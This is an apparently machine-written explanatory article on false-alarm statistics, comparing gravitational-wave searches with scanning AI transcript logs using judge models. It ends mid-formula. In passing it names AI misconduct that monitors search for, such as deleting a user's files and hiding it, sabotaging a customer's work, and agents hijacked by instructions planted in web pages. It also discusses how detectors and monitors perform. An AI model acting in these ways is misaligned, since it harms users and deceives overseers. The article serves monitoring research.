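# False-alarm control in searches for rare events, from gravitational waves to logs of AI model output

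## Rare events, false alarms and the two kinds of record

False-alarm control is a set of methods for estimating how many finds are accidents when people search a large record for something rare. Gravitational-wave astronomy relies on these methods more than most sciences do. Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space-time, and those detected so far come from pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. The detectors run for months at a time, most signals last a few seconds or less, and the instruments produce bursts of noise that can look much like signals. Even so, the searches had found 390 significant candidates by January 2025, a little over nine years after the first detection, according to *LIGO Detector Characterization* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026).

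Companies that develop AI have recently begun similar searches. They store what their models write and do, and some now scan hundreds of millions of these records for rare harmful acts, such as helping someone make a weapon or deleting a user's files and hiding it. These companies also get a list of candidates and need to know what fraction are false alarms.

### What a detector records

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has two detectors in the United States, one at Hanford in Washington State and one at Livingston in Louisiana. Each has two arms, 4 km long and at right angles. Laser light runs up and down both arms, and a passing wave makes one arm very slightly longer than the other. Strain is that difference in length divided by the length of an arm:

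$$h(t) = \frac{\Delta L(t)}{L}$$

The first gravitational wave that LIGO detected had a peak strain of about $10^{-21}$, which changes the length of a 4 km arm by a few billionths of a billionth of a metre. At that scale nearly everything disturbs the measurement, including ground motion, heat in the mirror coatings and the quantum behaviour of the light. The record is one long series of numbers. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026) reports 16,384 values a second, or about 4 terabytes a year, for each instrument. Most of the time, those values are mainly instrumental noise.

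Each observatory also records hundreds of thousands of auxiliary channels, which track conditions such as laser power, temperature and seismic motion. Staff use these channels to find the causes of noise. In the latest observing run, for instance, Hanford's data contained a comb of spurious frequencies spaced about 30 Hz apart. Glanzer and colleagues report that the source was a set of video cameras near the laser. The comb disappeared when staff switched the cameras off.

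### What a log of transcripts records

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record generated by the use of an AI system. A log can include what the user typed, the model's answer, its written reasoning, and metadata such as timestamps. If the model works as an agent, taking a series of steps on its own and using tools such as a web browser or a command line, the log also includes each tool call and its result. A transcript is the stored record of one conversation or agent run.

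People can't read all of these, so they use programs to search them. The simplest programs look for keywords. Dubois and colleagues tried this on runs in which agents attempted cybersecurity puzzles and some refused to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. "Sorry" must also appear in many transcripts that contain no refusal. Researchers therefore tend to use a judge, which is a model or classifier that reads the whole transcript and scores it for a given harm.

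Strain is a physical quantity that an instrument samples at a fixed rate, so astronomers count false alarms per year of observation. A log comes in separate pieces of very different lengths and has no natural clock, so people who scan logs usually count errors per transcript. As a result, "false-alarm rate" has two meanings. In gravitational-wave work, it is the expected number of noise candidates, per unit of observing time, that rank at least as high as a given candidate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, uses the term for the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, which other authors call the false-positive rate. Multiplying that share by the number of benign cases per day gives a rate in the astronomers' sense. For example, a judge that reads a million harmless transcripts a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them has a false-alarm rate of a thousand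 a day.

### Why most flags are false when the harm is rare

Both kinds of search score each piece of the record, ideally giving real events higher scores than noise, and keep every piece that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also lets in more noise. An invented log of one million transcripts, ten of which are harmful, can illustrate the standard measures of how well this works.

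| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The prevalence, the share of all transcripts in which the harm occurs, is 0.001%. The judge flags nine of the ten harmful transcripts, so its recall is 90%. It also flags about 1,000 harmless transcripts, which are false positives, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, is 0.1%. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, is only 9 out of about 1,009, or 0.9%, even though its recall is high and its false-positive rate is low.

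In symbols, with prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When the harm is rare, $\pi$ is tiny and $1-\pi$ is nearly 1, so precision depends mostly on how $f$ compares with $\pi$. Perfect recall would add one true flag to the nine. For half of its flags to be true, the judge would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, about 110 times lower than its current rate. A developer could easily miss this problem in testing, because the same judge would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless.

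A person can at least read a thousand transcripts. At the same rates, a log of 300 million would produce about 300,000 false flags.

Psychologists have studied the underlying mistake, the base-rate fallacy, since the 1970s. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical acts before they happen, describes the problem in monitoring, where a detector with high nominal performance still raises many false alarms because the bad event is rare. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false-positive rate needed to be.

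The effect also appears in measurements on AI agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for this and similar misbehaviour, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then worked out how one of their own detectors would perform if only 2% of runs were attacks. The detector was decent by the usual measure, scoring a random attack higher than a random harmless run 88% of the time. But its precision at 2% prevalence was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. By the formula above, the share of harmless runs it flagged was about a quarter of the share of attacks it flagged, so the same detector would have had a precision of about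 80% on an evenly split test set. A prevalence of 2% is still two thousand times that in the invented log.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of images and videos every day. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest as violations, roughly half of its detections are false. The team therefore tunes the model's instructions to lower the false-positive rate, as long as recall stays acceptable.

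### What happens when a search looks in many places

A p-value is the probability that noise alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration, 2019) reports tests of whether two stretches of Livingston data were consistent with stationary noise, meaning noise whose statistical properties stay the same over time. A quiet stretch gave a p-value of 0.74, which is no evidence against stationary noise. A stretch with a series of short noise bursts gave $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$, so stationary noise would produce a result at least that extreme about twice in a million tries.

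A transcript's p-value is the chance that a harmless transcript would score at least as high. This is different from the chance that a flag is false. In the invented log, all 1,009 flags have p-values of 0.001 or less, yet 99% of them are false.

A small p-value is also weaker evidence if it is the smallest of many. Suppose an analyst runs twenty independent tests on pure noise and counts a result as significant if its p-value is below 5%. Each test has a 95% chance of not being significant, so the chance that none of the twenty is significant is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false result, including a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of a striking false result rises as a search covers more places, which is called the look-elsewhere effect. The name became familiar outside physics in 2011, during the search for the Higgs boson.

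What counts as a place depends on the search. In strain data, it is each combination of a moment when a signal could arrive and a signal shape that the search tries. In a log, it is each combination of a transcript, a kind of harm and, arguably, a wording of the judge's instructions that somebody tried before settling on one. The wordings are easy to leave out of the count. Statisticians have formal corrections for multiple looks, but any correction requires knowing how many looks there were and how far they overlap. The 64% holds only for independent tests; twenty near-copies of one test would give a figure much closer to 5%.

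### Gaussian noise, glitches and alarming text

All of this would be fairly easy to manage if noise were always Gaussian. Gaussian noise follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which the average and the standard deviation (the typical size of a fluctuation) determine the probability of a fluctuation of any size. It is common because the sum of many small independent disturbances tends towards a bell curve, more or less whatever the individual disturbances look like, a result called the central limit theorem. In *Making sense of data*, a lecture course for gravitational-wave students, Gair (2023) lists detector noise as a standard use of the normal distribution.

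The tails of a bell curve fall quickly. A LIGO detector records about 1.4 billion strain values a day. If these were independent and Gaussian, about 400 a day would lie more than five standard deviations above the average, but only about one every 3,000 years would lie more than eight above it. So with purely Gaussian noise, a search needs only a slightly higher threshold to offset the look-elsewhere effect, even with an enormous number of looks.

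Real detector noise is close to Gaussian most of the time, but it also contains glitches, which are short bursts of non-Gaussian noise. *Analysis of LIGO glitches* (2025) reports an average of 77 an hour at Hanford between May 2023 and January 2024, compared with about 33 an hour in the previous observing run. The rate fell from 139 an hour in July 2023 to 68 in August, so one month's rate can be badly wrong for the next.

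Such counts depend on the threshold chosen, as Ashton, Talbot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the rate of glitches in interferometric gravitational wave detectors*. They plotted a day of bursts at Livingston by signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far a burst stands out from the usual noise. Weak glitches and ordinary Gaussian fluctuations overlapped, with no obvious threshold to separate them. The count fell steeply as the threshold rose to 10, then levelled off at up to a few an hour. Gaussian noise would not be expected to produce even one ten-standard-deviation value in the age of the universe. Signal-to-noise ratio isn't quite the same scale as standard deviations of a single value, but under no reasonable conversion could Gaussian noise explain bursts this frequent.

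The most troublesome type of glitch for some searches is the blip, a very short burst across a wide range of frequencies. Some real signals also fit this description. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts* (2025) reports about one blip an hour at each LIGO detector. Investigators have checked blips against vibrations, cosmic rays and environmental sensors, but still don't know what causes most of them. Very occasionally, glitches occur in both detectors at nearly the same time. Ashton and colleagues argue that this probably explains one candidate from June 2023, which the collaboration later retracted.

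In a log, the closest equivalent of a glitch is harmless text that looks alarming. A novelist might ask how a character could poison her husband, or a nurse might ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal. Such text scores high because it shares most of its content with harmful text, not because many small random disturbances add up, so there is no reason to expect a bell curve. At Pinterest, human experts who reviewed the language model's false positives typically found material close to the policy line, and rarely anything plainly innocent. Abbasi and colleagues measured how such look-alikes affect precision. They kept the detector, the threshold and the 2% attack rate fixed and varied only the share of look-alikes among the harmless runs. Precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

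Bunched scores can also limit the choice of threshold. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes cluster their scores at certain values, such as the ends of the scale. In *PreAct-Bench*, most models gave overconfident, polarised ratings, while human ratings were spread roughly evenly. If a thousand harmless transcripts and nine harmful ones all score 10 out of 10, raising the threshold cannot reduce the false alarms because 10 is already the highest score.

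Astronomers cannot calculate the glitch rate from theory either. They measure how often noise alone produces a candidate as good as the one they are assessing, partly by using what they know about their instruments and the signal. A real wave passes through both detectors almost at once, while most glitches appear in only one, and general relativity predicts what a merger should look like. A log of transcripts has no second detector, and no theory predicts what a harmful conversation should look like. Other parts of the method, such as counting how many times the data were searched or planting known examples to see whether the search finds them, don't obviously need a detector. The question is which parts of gravitational-wave practice depend on the physics of detectors and which apply to any search.

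## What theory says about correcting for many looks

The arithmetic of counting looks doesn't depend on the detector, so it is the same for strain data and for transcripts. The local p-value is the chance that noise alone produces a result at least this strong at one place chosen in advance, and the global p-value is the chance that it does so anywhere in the search. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. Searchers can sometimes calculate it exactly, but more often they can only bound or estimate it. For some searches, a small global p-value is the wrong criterion.

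### From one look to many

Suppose a search takes $N$ independent looks at pure noise, and each look has a chance $p$ of doing at least as well as some candidate. As in the earlier example of twenty tests, the chance that all of them do worse is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one does as well is

$$p_{\text{global}} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 20$, the formula gives the 64% found there. When $Np$ is much smaller than 1, the result is close to $Np$, so the trials factor is approximately the number of looks.

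Physicists usually quote a p-value as a number of standard deviations (σ) above the mean of a bell curve. The area under the curve beyond that point equals the p-value. Particle physicists ask for 5σ, a p-value of $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, before they announce a discovery. In *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect*, Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues (2016) calculate that a 5σ result that is the best of 50 independent looks has a global p-value of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or 4.18σ.

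If the looks aren't independent, the exact formula fails, but an upper limit survives:

$$p_{\text{global}} \le Np$$

The Bonferroni bound states that the chance of at least one false result in $N$ looks is no more than the sum of the chances of a false result in each look, however the looks are related. A searcher who wants at most a 5% chance of any false result can therefore accept only results with a local p-value below $0.05/N$.

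Gair gives his students an example in which gravitational-wave detectors run from January to August and record 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4 events. At the average rate of 7/8 of an event a month, a given month has about a 1.2% chance of four or more. But nobody had singled out August before seeing the counts, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the eight months would have four or more events. That chance is about 9.8% by Bonferroni and 9.4% by the exact formula, which is unremarkable. Having noticed August, the observers can test it alone in the next year's data without a correction. In the example, the next August has two events, which had a 13% chance of happening anyway.

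It can be hard to decide what $N$ to multiply by. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes three sizes of "elsewhere": one scan of one set of data, a family of related analyses, and everything a laboratory does. The same bump is less surprising under each wider definition. The paper asks only that researchers state which definition they used. A developer who scans for fifty harms every week faces the same choice. Repeated checks as the data come in also count as extra looks, unless the searcher uses a measure of evidence designed for them, such as the e-value.

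The 5σ convention began as a crude correction for many looks. Grosso and colleagues trace it to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that particle physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year and inspecting them by eye. Noise reaches 4σ about once in 32,000 looks, so physicists would see several false 4σ bumps every year. They would see a false 5σ bump only about once in 35 years. Around the same time, a physicist named Lynch wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no signal. The first person to try it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and didn't pick his own.

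### From a rate to a probability

A detector that runs for months has no obvious $N$. Its searchers start from a false-alarm rate instead, and convert it by cutting the observing time $T$ into $N$ short slots. If noise produces candidates this good at a rate FAR, each slot has a chance of about $\text{FAR} \times T/N$ of containing one. Putting that into the formula for independent looks and making the slots ever shorter gives

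$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\left(1-\frac{\text{FAR}\times T}{N}\right)^N \rightarrow 1-e^{-\text{FAR}\times T}$$

In six months of data, noise alone has a 39% chance of producing at least one candidate with a false-alarm rate (FAR) of one per year or lower. For a FAR of one per hundred years, the chance is 0.5%. The same formula works for a log, with the judge's false-positive rate in place of FAR and the number of harmless transcripts in place of the observing time $T$. To have only a 1% chance of any false flag in a million harmless transcripts, the judge would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100 million.

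The formula is wrong if false alarms come in bunches. Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests*, analyse a model of dependent tests in which the chance of any false alarm depends on the expected number of bunches, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the average bunch size. Suppose a search produces one false alarm on average. If false alarms arrive singly, the chance of at least one is 63%. If they arrive ten at a time, it is about 10%. Glitches often arrive in bursts. False alarms in a log could easily bunch too, for example if a whole class of students pasted in the same harmless chemistry question and the judge misread it every time.

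### Why overlapping looks count as fewer

In most searches, the looks overlap by design. A search for a narrow bump at an unknown position slides a template along the data, and after a small step the template covers almost the same data as before. Grosso and colleagues simulated such a search, with a range 10 units long and a template 0.2 units wide. For a local excess of about 3.2σ, they measured a trials factor of 48 with 100 positions and 50 with 350 positions, whereas a Bonferroni correction would have used 100 and 350. The extra 250 positions barely raised the trials factor because they retested the same fluctuations. The search's effective number of trials was about 50, meaning that it was about as likely to produce a false result as 50 independent looks.

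The most direct way to estimate the false-alarm probability for the whole search is to simulate noise many times, run the full search on each simulation, and find the fraction in which the strongest result exceeds the real candidate. This gives the right answer if the simulated noise matches the real noise. Establishing 5σ significance this way takes around 10 million simulations.

Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a way to do it with about a hundred. At each position $\theta$ the search computes a statistic $q(\theta)$, which measures how much better the data fit with a signal there than without one. For noise alone, $q$ at any fixed position behaves like the square of a standard Gaussian value, so $q = 25$ corresponds to 5σ. As $\theta$ moves along the range, $q$ traces a wiggly curve. For the curve to exceed some level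 $c$ anywhere, it must either start above $c$ or rise through $c$ at least once. Each such rise is an upcrossing. The global p-value therefore can't be larger than the chance of starting above $c$ plus the expected number of upcrossings:

$$p_{\text{global}} \le P(q > c) + \langle N(c) \rangle$$

Upcrossings of a high level are too rare to count in a small simulation. Upcrossings of a low level $c_0$ are common, and the statistician Robert Davies had already worked out how quickly the number falls as the level rises. When the search fits one signal strength,

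$$\langle N(c) \rangle = \langle N(c_0) \rangle \, e^{-(c-c_0)/2}$$

The searcher therefore counts upcrossings at a low level and extrapolates to a high one. In Gross and Vitells's example, 100 simulations crossed the level 0.5 an average of 4.34 times. At $c = 25$, which corresponds to 5σ, the formula gives $4.34 \times e^{-12.25}$, or about $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ upcrossings. The local p-value is $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ (their version counts dips as well as bumps), so the trials factor is about 37 at 5σ, compared with about 24 at 3σ. They checked the method against roughly a million simulations, and it agreed very well for large excesses. *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* (2022) reports that the bound approaches the true value at about 3σ.

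It may seem odd that the trials factor depends on how strong the candidate is. Gross and Vitells explain this by dividing the range into effectively independent regions, of which their example has 5.58. Besides choosing the best region, the search shifts the template within that region to wherever the noise fits best, and this extra freedom matters more for taller peaks. For large excesses the trials factor is roughly

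$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \times 5.58 \times Z$$

where $Z$ is the local significance in σ. In the discovery of the Higgs boson, the correction was considerable but not fatal. Grosso and colleagues report that the ATLAS experiment had a local significance of 5.9σ and a global one of 5.1σ, a trials factor of about 100.

A log has nothing that corresponds to $\theta$. Neither transcripts nor kinds of harm lie along a line on which the judge's score varies smoothly, so there is no curve whose upcrossings we could count. Looks can still overlap. Two wordings of a judge's instructions will mostly flag the same transcripts, so trying both amounts to much less than two independent looks. But finding the effective number of looks requires running every version on harmless transcripts and measuring how often the best one gives a false alarm.

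### Where each correction fails

Algeri and colleagues compared the corrections on 100,000 simulated data sets that contained only noise and 100,000 more with a weak signal added. They set every method to the 3σ level, which should give a false detection in 0.135% of the noise-only sets.

| Correction | False results in noise-only sets | Signals found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03% | 89.5% |
| Bonferroni | 0.04% | 45.2% |
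| Gross–Vitells | 0.09% | 53.2% |

Without correction, false results were about 22 times as common as permitted. Bonferroni produced less than a third of the permitted number, and because it was stricter than necessary, it found 45% of the signals, compared with 53% for Gross–Vitells.

Bonferroni overcorrects more as the grid of positions gets finer, and the grid spacing is usually arbitrary. On a coarse grid it does well. In a simulated search of gamma-ray telescope data with 80 positions, Bonferroni reduced a local significance of 5.92σ to 5.15σ, almost the same as the 5.19σ from Gross–Vitells. With few enough positions, Bonferroni can even be the less cautious of the two, because Gross–Vitells corrects for a continuous scan, which includes positions that were never tested. Grosso and colleagues found that Gross–Vitells could overstate the trials factor about twofold on very coarse grids.

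A more serious weakness of Gross–Vitells is that it relies on $q$ having the right distribution at every position, which requires enough data everywhere. This requirement is harder to meet when the signal has several unknown properties, because more of the places searched will have very little background. The simulations also take more computing time. Algeri and colleagues tested an alternative, published by Pilla and colleagues in 2005, that replaces the simulations with a geometrical calculation and suits searches over several properties. But in their tests, with up to 500 events, it produced too many false alarms. It had seemed to find more signals than Gross–Vitells in small samples, but that advantage vanished once they adjusted its threshold to give the correct number of false alarms.

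Their practical advice is to begin with the checks that need little computation. If a result isn't significant before correction, no correction will make it so. If it is still significant after Bonferroni, the searcher can stop. Only the results in between need the slower methods. In their simulations, this approach gave almost the same error rate and power as using Gross–Vitells every time, and only 2.9% of the noise-only sets needed the full calculation. It would work just as well on a log, provided the p-values were right.

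### Accepting a known share of false finds

The Bonferroni and Gross–Vitells corrections both limit the chance of even one false positive. That standard makes sense when a single mistake would be serious, such as when announcing a new particle or telling the public that a model sabotaged a customer's work. It is too strict for compiling a list of a few hundred transcripts for people to read, because a reviewer who opens ten transcripts and finds one harmless has lost only a few minutes.

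For lists, the usual target is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a simple rule that keeps it below a chosen level $\alpha$. The searcher sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha$$

and reports the first $k$ results.

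Suppose a developer tests whether a new model commits each of ten harms more often than its predecessor did, and will accept an FDR of 10%. These are ten invented p-values:

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Limit, $k \times 0.01$ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no |
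| 7 | 0.38 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | no |

The largest rank within its limit is 4, so the developer reports four harms, including the one at rank 3, even though its p-value was above its own limit. Bonferroni at the same 10% level sets a fixed limit of 0.01, under which the developer would report only two. With no correction, the developer would report five.

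Rank 3 is treated oddly because the limits control the estimated false share of the whole list. If the developer reports everything with a p-value up to $t$, noise will contribute at most $Nt$ false results on average. Among $k$ reported results, the estimated false share is therefore $Nt/k$, and requiring this to be at most $\alpha$ gives the rule. Stopping at 0.034 would give 0.34 expected false results among three, or 11%. Continuing to 0.038 lowers the share to 9.5%, with 0.38 expected false results among four.

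The guarantee holds for independent tests, and Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli later proved that it also holds for tests with a certain kind of positive correlation. If the tests can depend on each other in any way, the limits must shrink by a factor of roughly the natural logarithm of $N$, which is about 21 for a billion looks.

Grosso and colleagues simulated searches of 50 categories of particle collision, ten of which contained a signal, using a level of 5%. With Bonferroni, the searches found 3.4 of the ten signals on average, and 4% of searches had at least one false result. With the looser standard, Benjamini–Hochberg, they found 4.9 signals on average. An average of 4.1% of the findings were false, but 22% of searches had at least one false finding. Grosso and colleagues recommend Benjamini–Hochberg for screening, followed by a strict test on fresh data before anyone claims a discovery.

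Controlling the FDR doesn't make rare harms easy to find, though. In the invented log of a million transcripts, ten of them harmful, a list with nine true flags and one false one has a false share of 10%. At rank 10, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit on the p-value is $10 \times 0.1/1{,}000{,}000$, or one in a million. The judge in that example wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, which is a thousand times that limit.

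### The chance that one particular candidate is false

An FDR of 10% applies to a whole list, and candidates at the bottom of the list are nearly always more likely to be noise than those at the top. To decide about a single candidate, a searcher needs the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a candidate with exactly that score is noise.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, derives it from a simple picture. A share $p_0$ of all cases are noise, and their scores have density $f_0(z)$. The remaining share $p_1$ are real, with density $f_1(z)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a case with score $z$ is noise is

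$$\text{fdr}(z) = \frac{p_0 f_0(z)}{p_0 f_0(z) + p_1 f_1(z)}$$

The denominator is just the density of all the scores together, which the searcher can estimate from the data without knowing what real cases look like. Efron's example is a comparison of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where noise alone would have put 2.68. So about 2.68/17, or 16%, of those seventeen were probably noise. (A smoothed estimate came out at 24%.)

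The study also shows that a list with few false discoveries can miss most of the real effects. Efron estimated that about 420 of the genes were linked to the disease, but only 51 genes had a local false discovery rate below 20%. The rest of the linked genes had scores that noise alone would produce too often for them to make the list.

In those data, the local rate at the edge of a list was about twice the average rate for the list. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, therefore endorses using the average rate to choose the list and the local rate to grade the candidates on it.

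Gravitational-wave astronomers use the same quantity under another name. They call the probability that a candidate comes from space p_astro. In *A Search for Gravitational Waves from Binary Mergers with a Single Observatory* (2020), the calculation starts from $\mu_S$ and $\mu_N$, the rates of signals and of noise candidates per unit of ranking score. The probability of a signal is the signals' share of the total:

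$$p_{\text{astro}} = \frac{\mu_S}{\mu_S+\mu_N}$$

If a search expects $R$ candidates in total, then $\mu_S = R\,p_1 f_1$ and $\mu_N = R\,p_0 f_0$. The $R$ cancels, which leaves

$$p_{\text{astro}} = \frac{p_1 f_1}{p_0 f_0+p_1 f_1} = 1-\text{fdr}$$

The probability that a candidate is a signal equals one minus its local false discovery rate. *False discovery rate regression* (2013) gives this identity in general form and points out that Bayesians can read one side as the probability of a signal, while frequentists read the other as an error rate. *GWTC-3* (2021), a catalogue of gravitational-wave candidates, calls the local false discovery rate p_terr, the probability of terrestrial origin. Its complement is p_astro, the probability of astrophysical origin. *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025) notes that signals and noise are equally common at the score where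 p_astro is 0.5. The accuracy of published values has to be measured.

A false-alarm rate depends only on the noise, while p_astro also depends on how common signals are. *GWTC-3* warns that two candidates with the same false-alarm rate can have different values of p_astro, because detectors pick up pairs of black holes much more often than pairs of neutron stars. If signals of one type are nine times as common as noise at a given score, p_astro is 90%. For a type ten times rarer, at the same score and with the same noise, p_astro is 47%.

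For very rare harms the dependence is brutal. *E-values* (2019) rewrites the local false discovery rate in terms of the likelihood ratio $e = f_1(z)/f_0(z)$, which is how many times more common a score is among real cases than among noise:

$$\text{fdr} = \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1 e}$$

Efron assumed that at least 90% of cases were noise, and used a cut-off of 20%. If exactly 90% are noise, meeting that cut-off requires a likelihood ratio of 36. In the invented log, where one transcript in 100,000 is harmful, it requires a ratio of about 400,000. Even if the judge gave every harmful transcript its top score, that score would meet the cut-off only if no more than about one harmless transcript in 400,000 also got it.

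### Multiplying by N cannot repair a wrong tail

All of these methods need a noise distribution. Bonferroni, Gross–Vitells and Benjamini–Hochberg use it to calculate p-values, and the local false discovery rate uses it as $f_0$. People often assume that this distribution is Gaussian.

In a search with a billion looks and a threshold of 6, about one look will exceed the threshold by chance if the noise is standard Gaussian. If the noise instead follows Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, about 900,000 looks will exceed it. This distribution is also symmetrical and bell-shaped, but its tails fall much more slowly, and Gair lists it as a standard choice for heavy-tailed data.

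Part of the difference is that this curve is a little wider, with a standard deviation of 1.29. Rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1 removes that part:

| Noise distribution | Expected false alarms above 6 | Expected false alarms above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | 0.0000006 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 900,000 | 250,000 |
| The same, rescaled to standard deviation 1 | 290,000 | 73,000 |

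An analyst who assumes Gaussian noise and finds a candidate at 8 would calculate a local p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, multiply it by the number of looks, one billion, and report a global p-value of less than one in a million. If the noise follows the Student t distribution instead, it alone would be expected to produce around 250,000 candidates at least as strong. The analyst counted the looks correctly and applied the most cautious correction available, but the local p-value is too small by a factor of about 400 billion, and multiplying by the number of looks does not correct that error.

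Raising the threshold doesn't help much either. With the Student t noise, the threshold would have to be about 99 to restore a rate of one false alarm in a billion looks, and a judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't give a score that high.

Checking the bulk of the data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because 95% of values lie within 1.96 of the average in a standard Gaussian and within 1.99 in the rescaled Student t. The two curves differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands only in the far tail, which matters most for the search and has the least data to check.

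Real data can differ from the assumed noise distribution, and not only in the far tail. Efron applied Benjamini–Hochberg at the 10% level to two genetic studies, first with the standard Gaussian as the noise distribution and then with a bell curve fitted to the middle of each histogram, where most values should be noise. In a breast cancer study, the standard Gaussian gave 107 discoveries and the fitted curve gave none. In an HIV study, the standard Gaussian gave 22 and the fitted curve gave 180. The central peak was wider than the standard Gaussian in the breast cancer data and narrower in the HIV data. Shuffling the breast cancer patients between the two groups, a common way to imitate noise, reproduced the standard Gaussian almost exactly, so it didn't reveal the mismatch.

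Efron's fitted curve can correct the width of the noise distribution, but its tail is still Gaussian. For the rescaled Student t, the fitted curve would make things worse, because the middle of the t distribution is narrower than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Correlation between cases can also make the null scores in a given study spread more widely than the standard curve, even if each score on its own follows that curve exactly. Efron calculates that correlation like that in the breast cancer data could plausibly raise the standard deviation from 1 to 1.10, which more than doubles the number of noise values beyond three.

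P-values also need to be more accurate as the number of looks grows. Fan and colleagues point out that the error in each p-value has to be small compared with the limit it must pass, which under Bonferroni is $\alpha/N$ for $N$ tests. For 10,000 tests and an overall level of 10%, that limit is one in 100,000. They found that when each test averages $n$ measurements, a Gaussian or Student t calibration is generally accurate enough only if the logarithm of $N$ grows more slowly than the cube root of $n$. Resampling the data, instead of relying on a standard curve, relaxes this condition to the square root of $n$. Both results depend on averaging, which pulls the distribution towards a bell curve, but a transcript that a judge reads once has only one score.

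Searchers can avoid assuming a curve by ranking each candidate against a collection of known noise. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) uses such a method, which has a mathematical guarantee for the local p-values. The guarantee doesn't extend to the global p-value from Gross–Vitells, which also requires the whole scan to behave like a smooth Gaussian process. The paper describes that assumption as weakest in the extreme tail. Grosso and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most searches that use machine learning, the extrapolation from low levels isn't available and 5σ would again take about 10 million noise-only runs.

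Ranking candidates against known noise also can't distinguish between scores above the highest noise score in the collection. The search with a single gravitational-wave observatory ran into this limit. The searchers could measure the noise distribution at low scores, where nearly every candidate was noise. At high scores, there were few noise events to count, and any candidate might have been a real signal. They therefore had to extend the distribution with a model, and tried to choose one that wasn't too optimistic.

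## How detector data become ranked candidates

Gravitational-wave searchers try to reduce the heavy tail of the noise before they calculate significance, because correcting for the number of looks can't remove it. PyCBC, GstLAL, MBTA and other programs search LIGO data for mergers. The details differ, but each program compares the data with predicted signals, lowers the scores of matches that look like glitches, checks whether another detector recorded the same event, and ranks the remaining candidates.

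### The matched filter

Most signals are no larger than the noise around them, so looking for large strain values wouldn't find them. But general relativity predicts their shape. A matched filter slides a template, which is one predicted signal shape, along the data and measures at every moment how well the two agree. The result is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), $\rho$. *GWTC-5.0* (LIGO Scientific Collaboration, Virgo Collaboration and KAGRA Collaboration, 2026), which describes the methods behind the latest catalogue of candidates, gives it as

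$$\rho(t) = 4\left|\int_{f_1}^{f_2} e^{2\pi i f t}\;\frac{\tilde h(f)\,\tilde u^*(f)}{S_n(f)}\;df\right|$$

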